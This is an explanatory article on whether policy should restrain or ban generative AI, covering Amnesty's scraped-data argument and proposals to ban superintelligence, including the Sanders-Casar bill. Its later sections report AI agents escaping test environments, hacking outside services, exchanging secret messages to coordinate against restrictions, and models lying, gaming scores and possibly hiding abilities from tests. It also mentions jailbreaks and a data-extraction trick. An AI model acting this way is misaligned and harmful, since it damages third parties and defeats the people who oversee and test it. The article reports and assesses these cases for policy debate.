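# Should Public Policy Restrain or Ban Generative AI? The Arguments and the Evidence

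## What a ban or restraint on generative AI could mean

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code after training on large amounts of data. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the technology familiar to the public. Image generators and programming assistants are other examples. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some heads of AI companies have asked governments to restrain it. Their proposals range from a required notice telling people that they are talking to a machine to a permanent worldwide prohibition on the most capable systems, and people use the word "ban" for much of that range.

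### Training, inference and the frontier

A generative model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. To train a text model, the developer's software has it predict the next fragment of a document, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After trillions of fragments, the model can continue almost any text, and further training on good answers and checkable tasks turns it into an assistant. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. After training, each time somebody types a question, the computer uses the fixed parameters to calculate an answer fragment by fragment, which is called inference. Engineers call the calculation in both stages compute and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

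Rules on training AI models and rules on using them affect different people. Only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, so a rule on training applies to few companies and doesn't affect finished models. A rule on use has to reach everybody who deploys a model. This is even harder with open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known pause proposal, relied on this distinction in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wanted a very small pool of companies to stop new training runs and did not ask for a ban on systems already on the market.

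A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries may misstate the refund policy or reveal a customer's address, but the harm is limited. A frontier model, by contrast, is not built for a particular job, and its developers discover much of what it can do by testing it after training. Their worries include help with biological or chemical weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on what AI must never do, cites a rule in OpenAI's own safety framework under which the company must halt further development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards.

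Even a narrow product, such as a shop's chatbot that only answers questions about parcels, may well run on a rented frontier model. Legislators who want to single out frontier models therefore need a measurable substitute for capability, and the usual candidate is training compute. The Future of Life Institute proposed this measure in 2023, saying that most researchers considered it a good proxy for a system's power.

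### Forms of restraint

Disclosure duties are the lightest form of restraint. The developer or deployer must, for example, tell users that they are talking to a machine or tell a regulator what the safety tests found, but is otherwise unrestricted. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty for chatbots, and the campaigners for AI red lines list undisclosed impersonation of humans among the practices that governments could outlaw. A disclosure rule stops a company from passing off a bot as a human sales agent, but it allows the same bot, however persuasive, if a notice tells users that it is a machine.

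A use ban forbids a particular application and leaves the technology itself legal. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans applications that it classes as an "unacceptable risk", including social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. A model capable of social scoring can still be sold for other uses, so a use ban does not address worries about what the model itself can do.

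Under licensing, nobody may build or release a system until an authority has approved it, as with a new medicine. A bill by the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would create a permit system for advanced AI, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. A new federal department could adjust the threshold for needing a permit as the technology changed. Only development above that threshold without a permit would become illegal.

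A power to block models is a weaker restraint than a licence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for such a power on 30 November 2026, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under his proposal, independent testers would examine new models and the government could stop those it deemed unsafe. If the authority is too slow or short of staff to act, a model stays blocked under a licence but can be released under a blocking power.

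A moratorium halts an activity until a set date or until a condition is met. The standard example is the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023, which would have stopped the training of more powerful models but left existing ones in use. Amodei's outline contains a smaller moratorium, barring developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train future versions, which he urged Congress to adopt, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Customers could presumably use the new models in the meantime. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. No law requires that delay, so the company can end it when it chooses.

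A product ban forbids companies from offering a class of AI product. Amnesty International, for example, has proposed outlawing generative AI products built on scraped data, which is material that software has copied in bulk from websites. This would take most of today's familiar chatbots off the market, regardless of how capable they are or how carefully their makers have tested them. The ban would not cover products whose developers obtained the training data another way, such as by buying licences.

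Prohibition, finally, is a ban with no built-in end. The usual target is superintelligence, AI that would surpass human ability in nearly all cognitive domains. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban it are before legislators in the United States and Britain. The British bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, would prohibit companies from developing superintelligence even in a closed laboratory with no customers. A prohibition on superintelligence alone leaves every existing chatbot legal, so the most severe form of restraint can affect the fewest products now in use.

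This order is approximate, because a moratorium whose condition nobody can meet works as a prohibition, as does a licensing office that never grants a licence. What a rule covers also affects how restrictive it is, at least as much as its form does.

### One slogan, different demands

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on scraped text and sells it. The company plans a training run larger than any before, and it tells investors it hopes to reach superintelligence within the decade. A novelist, a computer scientist and a retired admiral stand outside its offices, all holding placards that read "Ban AI".

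The novelist objects to the copying of her books and wants the chatbot withdrawn, but she would accept the spring training run if the company pays for its data. The computer scientist wants that run stopped until outside experts have agreed on safety rules, but does not object to people continuing to use the chatbot. The admiral would allow both, provided that the company never builds a system nobody can control. These demands can conflict. If the company replaced the chatbot with a more powerful one trained on licensed text, it could satisfy the novelist, but training the replacement would be the kind of run the computer scientist wants to stop.

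Proposals to ban superintelligence also differ in how they define it. Hardin (2026), in the Future of Life Institute announcement *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined it as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The introduction to the announced statement, which thezvi quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets a higher bar by referring to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a much lower bar, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. It separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

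The bill could outlaw a model that is as good as a competent lawyer, doctor and programmer but no better than the best of them, even though such a model could fall well short of what the institute had in mind. The bill's summary also doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with, and on a strict reading a regulator could argue that some existing models already qualify.

### The calls for restraint since 2023

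The first large public appeal came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

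More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the launch, and the total later passed 30,000. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent AI researchers, along with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some early names were false, so the institute tightened its checks. Fortune also noted that the drafters demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. Within days, the institute conceded that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months, and described the pause as a way to build political will.

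Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, and others thought the letter drew attention away from present harms and toward science-fiction scenarios. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The laboratories did not pause, and no government required them to. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Some observers credited the letter with making governments take the subject more seriously.

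On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the next appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations General Assembly. It directly asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, with robust enforcement. According to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

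The organisers deliberately endorsed no particular limit, which can attract supporters who would disagree about which limits to set. Some of their examples would ban uses of AI, such as handing it nuclear launch decisions or conducting mass surveillance with it. Others concern what a system can do, such as replicating itself without human authorisation or resisting shutdown. These come closer to prohibition, because they would make it illegal to develop a system with the forbidden ability.

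Governments have moved slowly. Within days of the campaign's launch, a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The campaign also suggested limits on autonomous weapons, which countries have discussed at the UN for more than a decade. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that countries agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026). Even on his timetable, the framework would arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

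On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments should lift only once most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is also "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Other signatories include the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and later more than 130,000.

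The Statement sits between a moratorium and a prohibition because it sets conditions for lifting the ban. In remarks that Hardin published, Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That reading is fair if scientists can one day meet the safety condition, but if they cannot, the prohibition is permanent. A government that adopted the Statement would also have to decide who judges whether a consensus exists and how much support counts as buy-in, because the text specifies neither. The institute's 2023 letter had proposed a short halt to work already under way, while the Statement proposed an open-ended bar on something nobody had yet built.

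By the end of November 2026, the heads of two leading companies were asking for some restraint. According to The Business Times, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Amodei wanted development to slow down but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar responded to him the same night by calling for a ban, and Sanders intends to revive their bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

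Four positions have formed around these proposals. Amnesty wants governments to ban generative AI products built on scraped data. Backers of the Statement and the superintelligence bills want to prohibit superintelligence, and some would also pause frontier development. Others would license AI as governments license nuclear reactors, aircraft, medicines or food. Opponents of restraint would leave the technology largely unrestricted. The four camps disagree about how much risk the benefits would justify, whether law can keep pace with the industry, what past bans on generative AI and earlier technologies achieved, whether anyone could verify and enforce a worldwide halt, and whether voters and governments would support a ban.

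## The case for banning generative AI products built on scraped data

The human rights organisation Amnesty International argued for a product ban in its May 2026 briefing *Unlawful by design*, also circulated as *Violations in the Shell*. It argues that companies built these products by collecting personal data on a huge scale without asking the people concerned, and that this violates the right to privacy however carefully people use the products.

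### From scraped data to a ban

Amnesty would ban standalone generative AI products built through unlawful web scraping. A product is standalone if a company develops, deploys and markets it solely for its generative abilities, with its own interface for direct use. This includes chatbots and image generators, but not a word processor with an optional text generator, because the generator is an added feature of a larger product.

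The briefing's recommendations to governments define unlawful web scraping as the bulk collection of training data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". This presumably wouldn't cover a developer that scraped the web but reliably removed personal data. Amnesty's press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, omits this qualification and defines unlawful scraping as the bulk and mass collection of training data through the web. Under that wording, a cookery chatbot trained on millions of scraped recipes would be illegal even if none of them named anyone. The briefing's definition fits the argument better, because the argument is about privacy.

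The legal argument starts from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The UN committee that monitors the treaty has held that this protection covers how public authorities and private bodies gather and store personal information. The UN human rights office adds that people keep this protection when they share information publicly. A company therefore cannot defend copying someone's holiday photographs just by saying they were on an open web page.

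Interference with privacy can still be lawful if a clear law authorises it, it serves a legitimate aim such as public order, and it is necessary and proportionate, meaning that no less intrusive method would work and the benefits outweigh the harm. Amnesty says that scraping fails on proportionality. It has long held that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never proportionate, and it compares scraped training data to the image databases behind facial recognition, which companies also compile without people's knowledge or consent. It adds that most large commercial systems cannot function without scraping. If so, a rule about how people may use ChatGPT would not end the violation, because the product depends on scraping.

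The comparison with facial recognition is open to challenge. A facial recognition database exists to identify particular people, whereas developers use training text mainly to teach a model language and general knowledge, and most of the people mentioned in it are incidental to that purpose. A court could reasonably find that collecting the text is proportionate and that building the database is not. But personal details can survive training. In December 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to disclose sensitive personal data from its training material by telling it to keep repeating the word "poem".

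Amnesty's wording is also inconsistent. Its summary calls the systems "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law, while its conclusion says that many of their design features "appear incompatible with aspects" of that law. The treaty also binds states, while companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under UN principles that set a standard of expected conduct. Breaching those principles does not by itself take a chatbot off the market, which would require legislation.

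### What Amnesty examined

Amnesty looked at the models behind ChatGPT, DALL-E, Gemini, Midjourney, Llama, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek. It compared the products' technical specifications and policies with human rights standards, and drew on academic work, press investigations, other organisations' reports and its own earlier research. It did not run its own experiments on the models.

They also wrote to ten companies. Google, DeepSeek, Stability AI, Midjourney and VMware had not replied by publication. OpenAI said that it limits the personal information used in training, for example by excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of it. It also said that it trains its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals. Meta said it lacked time to respond to each part of the analysis and sent links to its human rights reports and usage policies. Microsoft said that an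 independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products. Amazon and Intel described their own checks on operations and suppliers.

OpenAI's reply matters most because scraping without protection is unlawful under the longer definition, and OpenAI claims to have some protection in place. Amnesty did not verify the claim and said it did not directly affect the findings. But whether ChatGPT is legal could depend on whether a partial filter counts as "protection", and the briefing contains no standard for how good a filter must be.

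Much of the detailed evidence concerns older models. Up to 60% of the training data for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reportedly came from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages that then covered at least 60 million domains. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training data, but Amnesty infers that newer models very probably build on and expand the same kind of collection. Its evidence on Gemini also comes partly from an earlier model, LaMDA, which Google trained on 1.56 trillion words of public text.

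The inference is sound for the scraping itself, since the privacy policies that Amnesty consulted in February 2026 show OpenAI, Google and Meta still gathering public web data for training. The inference is much weaker for particular defects. A trick that extracted personal data from ChatGPT in 2023 may not work on a 2026 model, since developers can change both the filtering and the later training. Outsiders can't check whether such defects remain, because the companies withhold the details. Amnesty says the scraping should count as unlawful if a developer neither discloses where its data came from nor has a process for excluding personal data.

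### Which products the ban would cover

The table below applies the two conditions, using the longer definition of unlawful scraping and assuming that the developers' current filters are not good enough.

| Product | Standalone? | Built on scraped data? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Gemini's chatbot | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Midjourney | Yes | Yes, through a database of web images | Banned |
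| Microsoft's Copilot inside Word | No, a feature of a word processor | Yes | Spared |
| Llama, downloaded as a file of parameters | Doubtful, as it has no interface of its own | Yes | Unclear |
| Adobe Firefly, an image generator | Yes | Adobe says it used licensed and public-domain images | Spared |
| A small model trained on one hospital's own manuals | Either | No | Spared |

The line between ChatGPT and Copilot is hard to justify on privacy grounds. Microsoft has used OpenAI's models in Copilot, so much the same model could draft the same letter in either product, but the ban would remove only ChatGPT. OpenAI could also try to avoid the ban by bundling ChatGPT with a calendar and a spreadsheet and selling the bundle as office software. Llama is also hard to classify. Amnesty examined it but defines a standalone tool as one with its own interface. A Meta chatbot built on Llama would meet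 that definition, but the model's parameters alone might not.

Amnesty would exempt small language models from a ban because developers can train them for a narrow field on local or industry data, they need less computing power, and Amnesty considers them more accurate. They may be more accurate at answering questions about a hospital's own procedures. But a model trained for one field would be a poor replacement for ChatGPT for someone who uses it both to debug code and to translate a lease.

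Firefly and the hospital model could still be banned. In the briefing's conclusion, Amnesty also calls for a ban on standalone systems that have "demonstrated patterns of discrimination", wherever their data came from. It doesn't say how much bias would make a pattern, and a strict regulator could probably find some bias in almost any general model.

### Bias, authors' rights, energy and water

Researchers have documented bias in many of these products. In a 2024 study that Amnesty cites, Geoffrey Currie and colleagues asked DALL-E for pictures of Australian pharmacists. Women make up 64% of the profession in Australia, but 69.7% of the pharmacists in the pictures were men and none had dark skin. A 2023 study led by Abeba Birhane connects such results with scraping. It found that hateful and stereotyped content increased as image datasets grew, and that racist associations worsened in the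 models built on them. DALL-E has changed since the pharmacist study, so those figures may be out of date, but an *MIT Technology Review* investigation in October 2025 found extensive caste bias in GPT-5.

Authors object that AI companies copy their work without paying for it. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers. According to Amnesty, the court found that OpenAI's models had infringed copyright by memorising protected works and reproducing them in response to simple prompts. The finding undermines the common defence that a model only learns general patterns from its training data and keeps no copies.

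Amnesty's ban would protect authors less than they might expect. A novel contains hardly any personal data, so a developer could comply with the longer definition by filtering out personal data and still train on the novel. Even so, The Freelance's *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights*, written for freelance journalists, says Amnesty's first two recommendations align closely with its readers' interests. The second would require companies to disclose how they collect training data, which would at least help writers find out whether a company had used their work.

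The environmental argument is that scraping on this scale leads to larger models, which need more chips, electricity and cooling water. Amnesty cites Google's 2024 environmental report, which shows that the company's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, and attributes the rise to data centres and suppliers. But Google's data centres also run search, email and video, and the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT appeared, so generative AI accounts for only part of the increase.

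A company-wide total can understate how serious the local effects are. Residents of Cerrillos in Chile and Querétaro in Mexico have opposed data centres in places already short of water. In its reply to Amnesty, Amazon said its Querétaro design uses air cooling and will not need a continuing supply of cooling water. If that is right, the design addresses the complaint about water without a ban on any AI product, though air cooling does not reduce the site's electricity use.

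### Whether the scraping is unlawful

Amnesty relies on human rights treaties, but a company in Europe first has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". A company can rely on legitimate interest if it has a lawful purpose, it needs the data to achieve that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose.

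European regulators do not treat scraping as unlawful in itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) in July and took comments until 30 October. *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that web scraping will almost always involve personal data and therefore fall under the GDPR. It interprets the draft as effectively ruling out consent as a legal basis and making legitimate interest the most likely one, though difficult to establish. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) points out that the rules also apply to companies that reuse datasets scraped by others.

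Whether a company meets the legal standard depends largely on its safeguards. The EDPB (2026) suggests excluding certain sources and kinds of data by default, and collecting only what is freely accessible. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* lists other helpful measures, including filters, published lists of scraped sites, opt-out tools and steps to stop a model memorising its training data. The standard is harder to meet for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Collecting it accidentally does not automatically break the law, but Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* stresses that there is no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment.

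The EDPB and Amnesty agree that a company must protect people's data, but disagree about whether it needs their consent to collect it. Under the draft, a developer may collect personal data without consent if the safeguards are good enough. Amnesty objects to any collection without consent, so it could want a product banned even if the company selling it satisfied every European regulator.

Good written safeguards do not show that past scraping was lawful. In January 2024, Italy's regulator, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, formally accused OpenAI of violating the GDPR. Poland's regulator opened its own investigation. But the law may soon become more permissive. Cybernews' *AI companies could gain wider access to Europeans’ personal data* reports that EU member states have backed an amendment under which using personal data to develop or run AI would automatically count as a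 legitimate interest. The European Parliament had not yet taken a position. Max Schrems, chairman of the privacy group noyb, called the plan "madness" and is prepared to challenge it in court. If the amendment passes, much of the scraping that Amnesty calls unlawful would be lawful under the GDPR, and the case for a ban would rest on the human rights treaties.

The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so the main American cases have concerned copyright. The central defence in these cases is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected that defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had copied a legal publisher's case summaries to build a competing search tool that did not generate text. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on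 books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. All three rulings came from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

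Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to withdraw Claude. Amnesty treats unlawful collection as a defect in the finished product, but Alsup considered the collection and the training separately, so a company could acquire a book illegally and still lawfully train on it.

### Ban, fine, deletion or payment

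Paying people for their data is a suitable remedy for authors, who sell their work anyway, but a poor one for violations of privacy. A person whose medical scan ended up in a training set never offered it for sale. Billions of people have also posted something online, so each person's share of any settlement would be tiny.

A fine punishes the company and may deter others. Under the GDPR, fines for the most serious violations can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover. But the company keeps the model and goes on earning money from it, and a rich enough company can treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

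A regulator can order a company to erase data it should never have collected, but the parameters of a model already trained on that data will still reflect it. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) reports the European Data Protection Board's admission that nobody can yet easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. Fully removing the data's influence may therefore require deleting the model and training a new one without that data.

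Amnesty's ban would have much the same effect on existing products. A company could return to the market with a model trained on lawfully obtained data, so the ban would be permanent only if nobody could build a competitive model that way. If a company cannot remove personal data from its model and the model keeps outputting it, ordering the product withdrawn is easier to justify than fining the company again.

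But the UN treaty that protects privacy also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and people use chatbots to find information and to write. A government may restrict that freedom only when doing so is necessary and proportionate. If filters and opt-outs would protect privacy well enough, banning ChatGPT would be hard to defend under the human rights law that Amnesty invokes.

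Opponents of a ban would deal with each harm separately. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), written by a former debate coach, sets out both sides and deliberately cites no evidence. Supporters of regulation argue that crawlers can respect privacy limits and licences, cleaner electricity can reduce emissions, and developers can filter bad outputs. Some opponents of a ban say that existing law is enough. Supporters of a ban reply that large models need so much text that scraping is the only way to train them, and that the remaining harms follow from scraping. The author dislikes the technology and rejects it for personal use, but prefers regulation to a ban for society as a whole.

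The claim that the harms are built into today's models is right about privacy and copyright. Those objections would largely disappear if OpenAI retrained ChatGPT entirely on licensed text with all personal data removed, whereas rules on how people use the current models would not help. The retrained model would use about as much electricity and water as the old one, but governments can limit both at the data centre, whatever software runs there, including the word-processor features that Amnesty would spare. Bias would probably shrink but not disappear, since licensed books and newspapers contain stereotypes too, so a regulator would still have to test the model's output.

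## The case for banning superintelligence and pausing frontier development

People who want to ban superintelligence worry about what a future model could do. Retraining ChatGPT on licensed text would not reassure them, because a system that nobody can control is just as dangerous if its maker paid for the training data.

Their central argument is that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, presents a draft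 treaty to prevent that outcome and states the argument more cautiously in its introduction.

It rests on four premises:

1. AI keeps becoming more capable and may come to surpass people at nearly all mental work.
2. Nobody has a proven method of controlling a system that capable.
3. Losing control of one could be irreversible.
4. A model's dangerous abilities may not show until its training is finished.

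If all four are true, governments have a strong reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence until somebody can show how to control it. They also have a reason to pause frontier development now, because if the danger shows only after training, developers who keep training larger models would get no warning before they built superintelligence.

### How well the premises hold up

The main reason to expect more capable AI is its recent progress. Scher and colleagues point out that about five years ago AI systems couldn't hold a conversation, and now they solve hard exam questions and, according to some large companies, write much of those companies' code. They also expect AI to take over AI research eventually, and cite independent experts whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033. Automated researchers might then produce a far more capable successor within months or a few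 years.

But the trend could stop, because progress so far has needed ever more chips, electricity and money. An AI that writes good code is also still far from being able to outmanoeuvre every government on Earth. Supporters of a ban reply that a serious possibility of superintelligence is enough to justify one, and that a ban would sacrifice little if nobody was going to manage to build it. This argument supports the ban but not the pause, which would delay new models from its first day, however distant superintelligence turned out to be.

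Doubts about control start with how developers make these systems. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts up to trillions of parameters, and not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can tell from the parameters why the model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a chosen goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, yet people also enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. In the same way, a model could come to pursue something that only happened to accompany good scores during training.

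Scher and colleagues cite the failures of existing models as evidence. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden material (jailbreaking), and models lie to users and exploit loopholes to score well without doing the intended task. A sceptic can fairly call these the temporary problems of a young technology. A jailbroken model, if anything, complies too readily with its user, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing a goal of its own.

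The MIRI researchers reply that developers who can't solve these easier problems have little reason to expect success with harder ones, some of which will appear only in systems too capable for anyone to correct afterwards. This is a good reason to doubt that control will work, but it doesn't show that control must fail. Scher and colleagues claim only that success is "far from guaranteed", which is much weaker than the book's claim and much easier to defend.

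The weaker claim may be enough for a ban. Two people who endorsed the American bill, for example, disagree about the odds of catastrophe. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong".

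It is harder to judge whether failure would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most disasters involving AI, including wars and engineered diseases, but they make an exception for a system capable enough to take control. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't account for human survival.

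One objection is that people could switch a superintelligent system off, since it would depend on data centres, power stations and the people who maintain them. Killing everybody is also far harder than killing a great many people. Supporters of a ban answer that a system cleverer than its operators would have every reason to behave well until it had copied itself to machines they didn't know about. They add that it could take control permanently without killing anyone. If it ran the economy and the armed forces, people could live comfortably but have no way of ever changing course.

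This premise has the least evidence of the four, because both sides are reasoning about how a superior strategist would act and nobody has one to study. Supporters see the lack of a safe way to test this as another reason for a ban, but it is also a reason to distrust confident predictions, including theirs.

Danger might be discovered too late because, according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Developers could reply that they can test saved copies of a model during training and proceed in small steps, so that each model is only slightly more capable than one they already understand. These precautions would remove much of the worry if the tests were reliable. But a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do, and a small step could matter a great deal if it took a model from assisting AI researchers to replacing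 them.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

In 2026 several models did damage before their developers released them or while outsiders were still testing them. All were agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs and using websites. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had also got into four other services.

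More than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The release says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from external testers' environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes all of these incidents as AI "escaping human control". That is a fair description of the OpenAI case. Meta's misconfigured test was a failure of ordinary computer security, but internet access alone doesn't make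 a model break into another company.

These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep today's agents within bounds. They also show that required approval before release can come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. They are much weaker evidence that failure would be irreversible, since the companies found out what had happened and reported it.

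The agents' motives also matter, but their messages alone do not show what they were trying to achieve. Sanders's office quotes some alarming ones, including "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational." These are a handful chosen from tens of thousands, and a model trained on human writing can produce the language of a robot uprising without planning one.

A supporter of the extinction argument can accept all of this, since the argument doesn't depend on malice. If the agents broke into strangers' servers in pursuit of some other goal, that would be a small example of the side effects that supporters warn about. But breaking into servers is very far from causing extinction. The agents had one unusually strong skill, hacking, and no demonstrated ability to survive a determined effort to shut them down. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could respond to the same incidents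 by asking for better-sealed test environments, which would cost far less than a ban. Those environments would also need to contain more capable models, though, and the ones used in July failed to contain existing models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

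The bill contains a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The ban would stop anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. Self-modification is on the list because of recursive self-improvement, which Casar named as a target of the bill in a press call, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

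The pause would start immediately and apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (train it further for a particular job), or deploy one that was not yet on the market. These rules would affect more than the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. For example, a university that had downloaded an open-weight model above the threshold could no longer adapt it for its own research.

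The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Congress would have to fund the department, the president would have to nominate a secretary, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. Government departments are also seldom fully staffed. A president who disliked the scheme could therefore prolong the pause by neglecting the department, and one who wanted to end it could declare a small staff sufficient and publish minimal rules.

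After the pause, the bill would require licensing for models that fall short of superintelligence. A company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A board of AI experts would advise the department.

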